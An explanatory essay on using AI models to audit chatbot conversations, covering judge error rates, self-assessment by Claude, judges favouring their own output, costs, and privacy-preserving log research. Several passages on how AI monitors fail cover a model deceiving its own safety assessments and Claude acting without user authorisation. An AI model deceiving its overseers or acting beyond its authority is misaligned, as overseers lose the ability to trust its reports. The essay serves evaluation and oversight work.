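When a company uses the same auditor to compare conversations with an old and a new version of a chatbot, the auditor's errors cancel out only if it makes the same errors on both versions.

Suppose the new version is exactly as harmful as the old one but adds more warnings about danger to its replies, and these occasionally cause the auditor to flag harmless conversations. The auditor's false-positive rate rises from 1 to 1.1 percent, and it flags 11,789 conversations instead of 10,790. If the company corrects this count with the old false-positive rate, it will conclude that harm has more than doubled.

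In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found large differences of this kind in real data. Fiedler scored judges by recall minus false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. Using one model's error rates to correct both could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing them across models, although this requires much of the work that sharing was meant to save.

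Adding more auditors doesn't remove the need for human labels either. A majority vote among three models helped at Pinterest, where it came within 1.8 points of a single human reviewer's F1 in one policy area and 0.6 points in another. A vote removes mistakes that only one model makes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that models and prompts are likely to share errors, so a company can't determine the true prevalence from their reports alone. If the company makes assumptions about the models' accuracy, it can calculate a range that contains the true prevalence.

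### Choosing the model and the wording

A company also has to choose which model to use and how to word its question, and these choices can change the conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested this on 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing on economics than another's. About 31 percent of the conclusions based on the best models' labels differed from those based on human labels, as did half of the conclusions based on small models' labels. The most common error was missing a real difference.

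These were open models from 2025 or earlier with at most tens of billions of parameters, so today's best models would probably do better. But neither accurate labels nor high agreement between human annotators guaranteed correct conclusions. Conclusions close to the threshold of statistical significance were wrong nearly 70 percent of the time.

Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where none existed, by choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of each question. Where there was a real difference, they could reverse its direction 68 percent of the time. Someone reading a study that did this would be unlikely to notice. A company under pressure to show that its chatbot is becoming safer could do the same, even unintentionally, by rewording the question until the numbers look plausible.

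Rewording a policy can distort the count of a rare harm even if it changes few verdicts. If a harm occurs 1,000 times in a million conversations and rewording changes about 3 percent of verdicts, as it did for several judges, then 30,000 verdicts change. Many of those changes would cancel out, but if rewording added just 1,000 more flags than it removed, the false-positive rate would rise by 0.1 percentage point, enough to more than double the estimate.

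A small number of human labels protected surprisingly well against false discoveries. With 100 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues found a nonexistent difference about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections brought false discoveries down to the expected level, but raised the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. Which error is worse depends on the use. A company looking for early signs of a new danger should tolerate more false alarms than one announcing that a danger has passed.

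Trying several models is fine if the company chooses between them by testing them against human labels rather than by the counts they produce. For *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, two researchers independently labelled 90 examples for each task, settled their disagreements and added ten examples they had agreed on earlier. They then compared 9 to 11 models and two to four prompt wordings against these 100 labels. This is good practice for common labels, but 100 random examples would probably contain no cases of a rare harm.

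Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and wording in advance and report every combination they tried. A company could likewise fix both before it looks at the quarter's logs. If it later changes either, it should run the old and new auditors on the same conversations, so readers can see how much of any change in the count comes from the auditor.

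## Is a separate auditor model worth its cost?

An auditor model rereads conversations the chatbot has already read, so the company pays for a second reading. This is cheap compared with human review, but the expense would be significant for a service with 170 million conversations a day. In 2026 Anthropic began using a far cheaper design called self-assessment, in which the chatbot judges each conversation just after replying. This makes the review less independent, because the model judging the replies also wrote them.

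### The price of a second reading

When a language model reads a conversation, it calculates a set of numbers for each token and stores them in memory, in the KV cache. It reuses these numbers for each new token it writes, so it doesn't have to reread the conversation from the start. A separate auditor model has different weights, so it can't use the chatbot's cache and has to process the raw text itself.

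Suppose an average conversation has 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words), the auditor's rules and questions take up another 500, and the auditor writes a record of 100 tokens. In late 2025, Anthropic launched its small model Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Opus 4.5, its large model of the time, cost five times as much on both counts. At those prices, auditing a million conversations would cost this much:

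| Auditor | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $2,500 | $500 | $3,000 |
| Large model | $12,500 | $2,500 | $15,000 |

Newer models have other prices, but the bill changes in proportion. People paid $50 an hour would cost $2.5 million for the same work.

The design of the audit can affect the cost as much as the choice of model. An auditor that checks ten rules in ten separate runs reads the transcript ten times, which would bring the large model's bill to $150,000. Auditing after every reply is also expensive. If a conversation has five exchanges of 400 tokens each, the auditor reads 400 tokens after the first reply, 800 after the second, and so on up to 2,000. The total is 6,000 tokens, three times as many as in a single reading at the end.

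At the scale of ChatGPT, the small model would cost about $500,000 a day and the large one about $2.6 million, or more than $900 million a year. OpenAI would pay its own computing costs instead of these retail prices, so the auditor's cost as a percentage of the chatbot's is more informative. If the chatbot is the large model and wrote 1,200 of the 2,000 tokens, the conversation costs about 3.4 cents at the same prices, ignoring a small charge for rereading earlier turns. A large auditor would add about 44 percent to that and a small one about 9 percent.

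In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16 percent of its total compute to safety reasoning, or about 19 percent on top of the compute used for everything else. OpenAI's safety reasoning includes blocking unsafe images and videos while a model is generating them, so an overnight audit of text could well take less compute.

### Screening in stages

The usual way to save money is to have a cheap model read everything and pass only the suspicious conversations to a better one. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner reads.

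If the small model in the table reads a million conversations and passes on 7 percent, as the screening model did in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, the large model reads 70,000. The total cost is $4,050, compared with $15,000 if the large model read all of them.

The drawback is that each stage misses some harmful conversations, and the losses add up. Suppose 1,000 of the million conversations are harmful and the screening model passes on 90 percent of them. If the large model catches 90 percent of those 900, the two stages together catch 810, or 81 percent. If a human reviewer then recognises 90 percent of the harmful conversations that reach them, the figure drops to 73 percent.

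The 81 percent figure holds if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. If each model catches 90 percent of all harmful conversations, the pair still catches 90 percent when both miss the same ones, but only 80 percent when they miss entirely different ones.

A company that tests its large model only on the conversations that reach it will measure 90 percent and miss the 100 harmful conversations that the first stage filtered out. To include those, it has to test the whole chain on conversations sampled before the first stage.

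The auditor can't recover harmful conversations that the screening model misses, so the screening model should send it too many conversations rather than too few. Suppose that sending 20 percent of conversations instead of 7 percent raises the screening model's recall from 90 to 98 percent. The company would then catch 882 harmful conversations for $6,000 instead of 810 for $4,050. Each additional one costs about $27, which seems well worth paying to catch a suicide plan but not a rude reply.

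A test on emails suggests that cheap models are better suited to screening than to final verdicts. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, from the email security company Abnormal AI, compared 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on the company's hardest real cases. Many were decision models like Jev, which can process an email and several questions in one pass without generating text, so they cost about as much as reading the input alone. Larger models generally did better, but each improvement cost far more than the one before. At 99 percent precision, every open model the company ran on its own machines caught only a small fraction of the attacks. OpenAI's decision model caught most of the attacks that one of the leading general models caught, at a fraction of the cost.

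The first stage can cost even less if it reuses computation the chatbot has already done. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe, a very small classifier whose input is the numbers Claude produces internally during a conversation. The probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which checks both the user's messages and Claude's replies.

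TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* reported in 2025 that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the new design cut the computational overhead more than 40-fold and flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the earlier system. These classifiers block replies in real time, so their false alarms must be much rarer than an auditor's.

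### How self-assessment works

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

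Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't enter the conversation Claude reads for its next reply, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Business Today reports that the system covers a large part of Claude's traffic and every model released since Claude Fable 5.

Claude's assessment takes little compute because the conversation is still in the KV cache. Claude has to process only the new instruction and write about ten tokens. That figure must be for ordinary conversations, since the explanation alone would take more. If the instruction has 30 tokens, Claude processes 200 tokens in total to make five assessments in a conversation with five replies. A separate auditor that read the finished conversation once would process 2,600.

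凤凰网 reports that the added computation was less than 2 percent on real traffic. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, contrasts this with about 24 percent for an earlier Anthropic system, which closely matches the overhead of the first constitutional classifiers. The comparison makes separate classifiers seem to need more computation than they now do, because Anthropic had already replaced that system with the probe and its second stage.

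Claude also doesn't need to reread the rules each time, because it learned them in training. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read all the safety rules and wrote model assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. This training taught Claude to produce only the assessment, not the conversation before it, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate the harmful requests. In a second stage, Claude practised in simulated conversations and earned rewards on six measures, such as choosing the right category and assigning a priority close to the stronger model's.

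A company that rents its chatbot can copy part of this. Some providers charge much less for text still in the cache, so the pharmacy could add its audit questions to the end of each conversation before the cache expires. If cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, a large model's bill for a million conversations would fall from $15,000 to $6,000. Most of that $6,000 would pay for reading the pharmacy's rules and writing the records. But caches usually expire long before an overnight audit would start.

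### What the 78 percent measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of those it labeled high-priority, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The stronger classifier, a model given written instructions, costs more to run.

The 78 percent figure is recall measured against another model's verdicts. If the stronger classifier finds 90 percent of real misuse, self-assessment finds 78 percent of that, or about 70 percent of real misuse, plus an unknown share of what the classifier misses. Some of the conversations used to calculate the 78 percent may also have been harmless and flagged by the classifier by mistake.

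Prothom Alo describes the 1 percent as the share of safe conversations that the system wrongly flags. The stronger classifier's verdicts were the reference labels, so "safe" presumably means that this classifier found nothing wrong. If so, some of the apparent false positives could be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

Under that definition, more than nine in ten flags would still be wrong if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful. Anthropic does not send every flag to people. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the day's flags by organisation every night and refers any organisation with several high-priority flags to the safety team.

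Grouping flags by user removes many false alarms because random mistakes rarely fall on the same user. If mistakes were independent, someone with ten harmless conversations in a day would receive three or more false flags only about once in 9,000 days. But mistakes often aren't independent. A crime novelist, for example, will keep triggering the same one. A business customer with a million conversations a day will get thousands of false flags, so for large accounts the share of flagged conversations is more useful than the number.

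Larger models assess themselves much better. 凤凰网 reports that across four sizes of model, recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate rose from about 16 percent for the smallest to 96 percent for the largest. The 96 percent is higher than Fable 5's 78 percent, so the two tests probably used different conversations. A company with a small chatbot shouldn't expect Anthropic's results, and it may need a separate auditor because its own model isn't capable enough.

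Anthropic also tested whether self-assessment could find kinds of misuse that were missing from its training examples. When it removed the examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, Claude still caught nearly as many such cases. 凤凰网 puts the share caught at 80 to over 90 percent for fraud, and Prothom Alo puts it at about 90 percent for the omitted threats. Claude had surely read about fraud elsewhere in its training, so fraud was new only to the assessment task. The result is good evidence that a company doesn't need labelled examples of every familiar crime, but weaker evidence that self-assessment would catch harms nobody has described yet.

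Self-assessment has found misuse that other tools missed. In August it detected more than 100,000 violations involving child sexual abuse by a single business customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. A gap that large is a strong reason not to rely on separate classifiers alone. However, self-assessment is a weaker defence against determined misuse than real-time blocking, for which Anthropic still relies on other safeguards.

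### What the chatbot is poorly placed to judge

The assessment that Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe mostly concerns the user's request. The man who asked the pharmacy's chatbot about warfarin and ibuprofen made no harmful request, so it would probably not flag his conversation. It wasn't designed to find the false claim or the pharmacy's broken rule. The 2 percent figure therefore covers only part of what a separate auditor does.

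Adding a question about accuracy wouldn't help much, because the chatbot would probably repeat its mistake. A separate auditor with the leaflet and a search tool can find the error, though the extra reading adds to the cost.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that small moderation models often miss the context but are at least isolated from whatever persuaded the chatbot to cooperate. Self-assessment assumes that the chatbot will see the exchange differently after it has replied. O'Shei adds that a business that relies only on its provider's self-assessment has no independent check. He expects most businesses to combine the chatbot's own judgement with fixed controls that it can't override.

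A chatbot may also have an incentive to grade itself well. This matters little when it reports a user's fraud, but more when it reports its own conduct. According to 凤凰网, a future model that had learned to deceive users could also deceive Anthropic in its assessments. The same article says self-assessment has recorded cases in which Claude acted without the user's authorisation, so Claude does sometimes report itself. Finding out how often it fails to do so would require another reader.

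Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the company's own risk report. The model had access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, and took 24 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review opened with a statement that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's work. Readers still can't tell from this honest disclosure whether the review is too kind.

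### Do models favour their own work?

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) distinguishes these cases by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. If outside judges rank an answer third and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the answer's quality can't explain the difference.

In this test of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. This included Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgements. First-place counts alone would therefore not have revealed its favouritism. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for answer order and for judges that rated all answers favourably.

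Hiding the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8 percent. The judges seem to favor answers similar to their own, whether or not the names are shown.

This makes one of Anthropic's reassuring results less convincing. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models give a transcript a higher score when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Sonnet 4.6 showed more favouritism, and Haiku 4.5 showed even more. But the test measures only the effect of the label. If the medical result carries over, most of the bias would be present with or without the label, so the test would miss it.

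The favouritism may extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. Among models based on Qwen, judges favoured the output of a different family member in nine of 12 pairings. If each pairing were equally likely to lean either way, nine or more would show this preference about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

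*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges favoured both answers from their model family about as much as they favoured their own. However, the family figure included judges' scores for their own answers, so it doesn't show that a judge would favour an answer written by a sibling model.

*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to child-safety risks, found little sign that judges favour chatbots from their own model family. It compared chatbots' failure rates as graded by several leading models, individually and in combination. The comparisons between chatbots were about as stable across judges as across repeated runs of the same test, whereas favouritism should have led each judge to report fewer failures for its own family. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro when it judged alone, and it also agreed least with people.

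The difference may come from the kind of question. Ranking medical answers leaves more room for a judge's taste in style and emphasis than deciding whether a reply put a child at risk does. If so, an auditor that answers narrow questions about written rules should show less favouritism than one that grades overall quality. This is plausible but untested here, since the two studies also used different models and subjects.

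The bias matters most when a company compares chatbots from different developers. Suppose two chatbots each give 1,000 faulty replies, and the auditor catches 72 percent of those from its own developer's chatbot but 80 percent of those from the other. The company would count 720 faulty replies against 800 and might buy the first chatbot in the mistaken belief that it is more reliable.

### Does another developer's model solve the problem?

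Using another developer's model as the auditor removes the most direct form of self-preference, because the auditor no longer judges its own replies, but it doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites 2025 research in which judge models favoured models that behaved like them, even those from other families. It also cites work linking self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. Developers train their models on much of the same public writing and often on other models' output, so models from different developers may find the same text predictable and accept the same false claims.

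*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests how much a judge from a second developer adds. A model played distressed users in 57 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which come from different developers, then scored the replies from one to ten on criteria such as whether the chatbot recognised a crisis. The two judges' scores differed by at most one point 93 percent of the time, and both ranked the chatbots in the same order.

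Chacón Sartori had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore the same conversations with stricter instructions, which replaced each general score with five pass-or-fail questions. For a crisis, one question was whether the chatbot had asked about the user's safety. The stricter scoring showed that the first scores had been inflated on 10 of the 19 measures, even though the earlier result would normally count as a successful check.

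GPT-5.4, the second developer's model, had largely agreed with those inflated scores. Asking the first model stricter questions exposed the problem. Those questions may be too harsh, since Chacón Sartori didn't compare either set of scores with clinicians' ratings. Even so, a company should rewrite its questions before it pays for a second auditor.

A second auditor is worth having only if it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose two auditors each catch 800 of 1,000 faulty replies. If their mistakes are independent, about 40 faulty replies get past both, and together they catch about 960. If 150 get past both, together they catch only 850. Running both doubles the cost, and it also roughly doubles the false alarms if those don't overlap. To find out how many faults both auditors miss, the company needs human labels, including labels on replies that neither auditor flagged.

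Another developer's model can also be less accurate, and coming from a different company doesn't by itself make it a better check. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people least often of the judges in *CAREBench*, but it had agreed with them most often in Liu and colleagues' test of replies governed by several rules. An auditor's record on one task is a poor guide to how well it will do on the next.

Changing how an auditor checks conversations may make it more independent than using a model from a different developer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that probes inside the chatbot and separate classifiers picked up partly different signals, and that combining them could protect better than either alone. Similarly, an auditor that searches a drug database has evidence the chatbot lacked, even if the same developer made both models.

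### Paying for independence where it matters

A company could combine the two designs by having the chatbot assess every conversation, then sending the flagged ones and a random 1 percent of the rest to a large separate auditor. If self-assessment also flags about 1 percent, the separate auditor reads roughly 20,000 of every million conversations. At the prices above, that costs about $300, compared with $15,000 for reading all of them.

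The random sample checks the chatbot's honesty and blind spots. If 2 percent of the conversations that the chatbot passed contain a false claim about a medicine, about 200 of the 10,000 sampled conversations will contain one. If a harm occurs in only one conversation in 5,000, the sample will include about two cases, too few to show whether the chatbot is missing many. To check for harms that rare, a company could have the separate auditor read every conversation from one day each quarter. At a million conversations a day, this would cost $60,000 a year.

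The pharmacy has less reason to economise. If it has 100,000 conversations a month, a large separate auditor would cost $1,500, the same as 30 hours of human review at $50 an hour. The pharmacy most needs to find false statements about medicines and breaches of its own rules, and the kind of self-assessment Anthropic describes doesn't check for either. It should pay for the second reading of every conversation and give the auditor the leaflets and the interaction database. It could choose a model from a different developer than the chatbot's, if that model does at least as well against the pharmacists' labels.

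## Who may see the conversations, and who checks the auditor?

Even when a company uses another developer's model as its auditor, outsiders have only the company's word that the auditor works. To check it, someone has to read conversations the auditor has labelled. The pharmacists discovered that their auditor had missed four dangerous replies only because they read all 1,000 logs themselves. But chat logs contain details about people's illnesses, debts and marriages, and most users never agreed to share them with a university or a newspaper.

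Anthropic has let outside researchers study its users' conversations without reading them. In a copyright case, an American court made OpenAI hand over its users' actual conversations, with identifying details removed.

### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic Insights was called Clio until 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a sample of conversations into a list of common patterns:

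1. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Another model converts each written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the answers into groups, placing each one in the group whose average it is closest to.
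4. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. Claude looks at examples from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private information.
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
7. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can browse thousands of them.

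If the pharmacy used this system, it might summarize the conversation about warfarin as "the user asks whether two medicines are safe together" and put it in a large group about drug combinations. An analyst would see the group's title, description and size, but no mention of the man's bleeding gums.

Each group must include conversations from a minimum number of accounts, because otherwise one person with hundreds of similar conversations could form a group alone. Tamkin and colleagues also count information as private if it could identify a small community or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

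In an accuracy test, Clio assigned 94 percent of 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics to the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real Claude conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. Both results are good, though the accuracy test covered only topics. Clio was also cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

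Anthropic uses a different version for safety work, which has no minimum group size, skips the final privacy check and lets staff trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users this and says that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. In one case, the safety version grouped requests for search-engine keywords from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff found that the accounts were working together and banned them. The research version would have hidden the account names staff needed to do this.

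### The 2026 pilot

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three outside groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford and Oxford labs studied the Claude.ai chatbot, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The samples included only conversations from consumer accounts, not business customers.

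The researchers never saw a conversation. They received the groups' descriptions and sizes, plus tallies for multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's staff read every description first and edited or removed some of them. Anthropic gives these shares for the open-ended questions:

| Partner | Groups edited or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
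| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The withheld material described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic shared most other evidence of misuse and told the researchers which groups it had changed and why. Publishing working methods for defeating safeguards would be reckless, but anyone auditing those safeguards would want this material. Anthropic could show it to a vetted evaluator in confidence.

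The contracts limited Anthropic's review to four subjects: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, the company's confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The researchers can publish findings that embarrass the company. Anthropic asked them to correct parts of their description of its method. It has also released the data, so others can check the researchers' conclusions against the same groups and tallies.

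Anthropic reports that the Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. The user set the direction in nearly three quarters. The Oxford team's early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users and its refusals to pushback from users. METR's preliminary analysis suggests that newer models save programmers more time.

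These findings are useful for understanding how people use Claude, but none measures how often Claude gives false advice or mishandles a crisis. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can do independent research on private logs. It is weaker evidence of whether they could audit an unwilling company, because Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis and had the final say on which data to share.

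### Could anyone identify a user?

Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. The test assumed an attacker with access to the open web, social media, public records and the best AI models. The specialists would have succeeded by linking a named person to something they had discussed with Claude, or by revealing a company's unannounced plans or a sensitive fact about a small group.

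The specialists couldn't identify any users, but they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

A higher minimum group size protects users better but also hides more. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse. An outsider using this system could learn that thousands of people had asked about guns, but not that one user was planning a shooting.

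The Imperial test covered only the material Anthropic was about to publish, not how the company stores the original conversations or which employees can read them.

### When nobody can check the question

Suppose the pharmacy lets a university study its logs in this way. The researchers want to find reports of side effects, so they ask the model, "Does the user report a problem with a medicine?" The model also answers yes when a parcel is late or a bottle is cracked, and the researchers receive a large group called "Users reporting problems with their medicines". Anyone who read ten of the conversations would notice the mistake, but the researchers can't read any of them.

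Anthropic calls such errors hard to catch. Its own teams reword their questions repeatedly over several weeks, but the outside researchers couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions instead on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. But people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, so some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. The pharmacy's researchers could have the same trouble, since a public collection would contain very few conversations with people waiting for a delivery of tablets.

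Anthropic removed all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. The shares in the table don't include this removal. Anthropic was probably right, but the researchers had no way to confirm it, and a less honest company could give the same reason for removing an embarrassing result.

The researchers could check the model's labels, with no loss of privacy, by mixing a few hundred invented conversations with known answers into each run. Invented conversations tend to be tidier than real ones, so a better check would use conversations from Claude users who had agreed to let researchers read them. Even 100 of these would catch a mistake as large as the one about parcels.

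### Secure hardware and differential privacy

When a company shares only summaries, outsiders must also trust that it ran the analysis it described. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) addresses this problem with special hardware and a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal.

The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps its data hidden even from the computer's operator. It can also produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running. In Google's design, a user's device encrypts the data before uploading it, and only an approved program inside the environment can obtain the key. Google publishes the program's code so outsiders can check what it does with the data. A language model inside the environment answers a question about each record, and only combined statistics leave the environment.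 Google first used this design for Recorder, its transcription app for Pixel phones.

The statistics have differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the published result. For any possible result, and for any person in the data:

probability of the result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without it

In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one person's data can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, and at ε = 1 by a factor of at most about 2.7.

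Suppose the pharmacy publishes a weekly count of customers who mentioned suicidal thoughts. If someone already knows whether every customer but one did, an exact count reveals whether the last one did too. To prevent this, the pharmacy adds random noise to the count. At ε = 1, the standard method keeps the published count within about 3 of the true one 95 percent of the time. An error of 3 hardly matters if the true count is 400, but it makes a count of 2 almost useless. At ε = 0.1, a stricter privacy setting, the margin grows to about 30.

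These margins assume that each customer adds at most one to the count. If the pharmacy counted conversations and let each customer contribute up to ten, it would need ten times as much noise. Each new release also reveals a little more about customers, so the company has to divide a total ε among the year's releases.

Minimum group sizes are simpler than differential privacy but don't offer its guarantee. In Anthropic's example, 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium. The system hides the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Tamkin and colleagues didn't use differential privacy because it is difficult to apply to written descriptions. It works by adding noise, and there is no obvious way to do that to a sentence as one would to a number.

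Google's approach makes it much harder to lie about which program ran, but it doesn't fix the badly worded question. The auditor would still count the late parcels as side effects, even on a perfectly secure computer. Researchers have also broken protected hardware several times, often with physical access to the machine, which a company has in its own data centre. And a chatbot company usually keeps readable logs on its servers, so a secure analysis doesn't stop its staff from reading the conversations there.

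### Public and donated conversations

Researchers avoid many of these problems when users agree to share their conversations. WildChat's creators offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and published about a million of the resulting conversations. The dataset is good for testing an auditor model because anyone can run the auditor on it, read what it flagged and look for what it missed. It is still a poor source of harm rates for today's chatbots, because the models are old and people who know that strangers will read their messages may avoid the subjects an auditor most needs to understand. Tamkin and colleagues also found an unusually large number of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat.

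Donated logs come from people's ordinary use of a chatbot. Users can usually download their own history, and researchers can interview them about what happened next, which isn't possible with anonymous logs. The 19 people who gave their conversations to Moore and colleagues supplied nearly 400,000 messages. But donors are volunteers, so even a very large collection wouldn't show how common a harm is. Donors can also consent only for themselves, and a long conversation about a divorce contains a lot of private information about the other spouse.

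### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The largest known disclosure of chatbot conversations to outsiders came from a lawsuit. The New York Times, other news organisations and some authors accuse OpenAI of training its models on their work without permission. They wanted the chat logs partly to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered 20 million from the tens of billions it had kept, and the news organisations accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

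Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. The other conversations mattered because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT competes with the original articles. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but considered it adequately protected by the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting the use of the logs. He also noted that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped. But few of those users can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to receive the messages.

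Removing identifying details nearly made the evidence useless. OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say in their motion for sanctions that even this version hid many of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

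They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations it should have kept, some after Wang had ordered it to preserve them. They say that OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million conversations in the agreed sample because of deletions and a processing error, and that this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. OpenAI denies that it broke the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). The motion was apparently still undecided in early December 2026.

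Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang had also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million older logs, created before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

Both sides have now searched the 20 million conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 cases in which ChatGPT had reproduced the plaintiffs' work word for word, or 0.00012 percent of the sample. OpenAI puts the rate found by experts for The Times and the Daily News group at 0.00011 percent. The two sides could reach such similar figures only because both had the text of the conversations.

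The agreement doesn't settle whether the sample was fair. If it was, 24 cases in 20 million conversations would still mean at least 12,000 among tens of billions. The plaintiffs also complain about close paraphrases, which a search for identical wording misses. An auditor model could look for those, but the two sides would then have to agree on how close a paraphrase must be to count.

In September, the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6. Stein had not yet ruled when Hendrix wrote five days later.

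In a different court, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley went further on December 3, 2026, and ordered the public release of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT logs, according to Head Topics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*. She allowed OpenAI to hide only narrow passages, such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law that protects some electronic messages, but she found that OpenAI hadn't shown the law applied to ChatGPT in this case.

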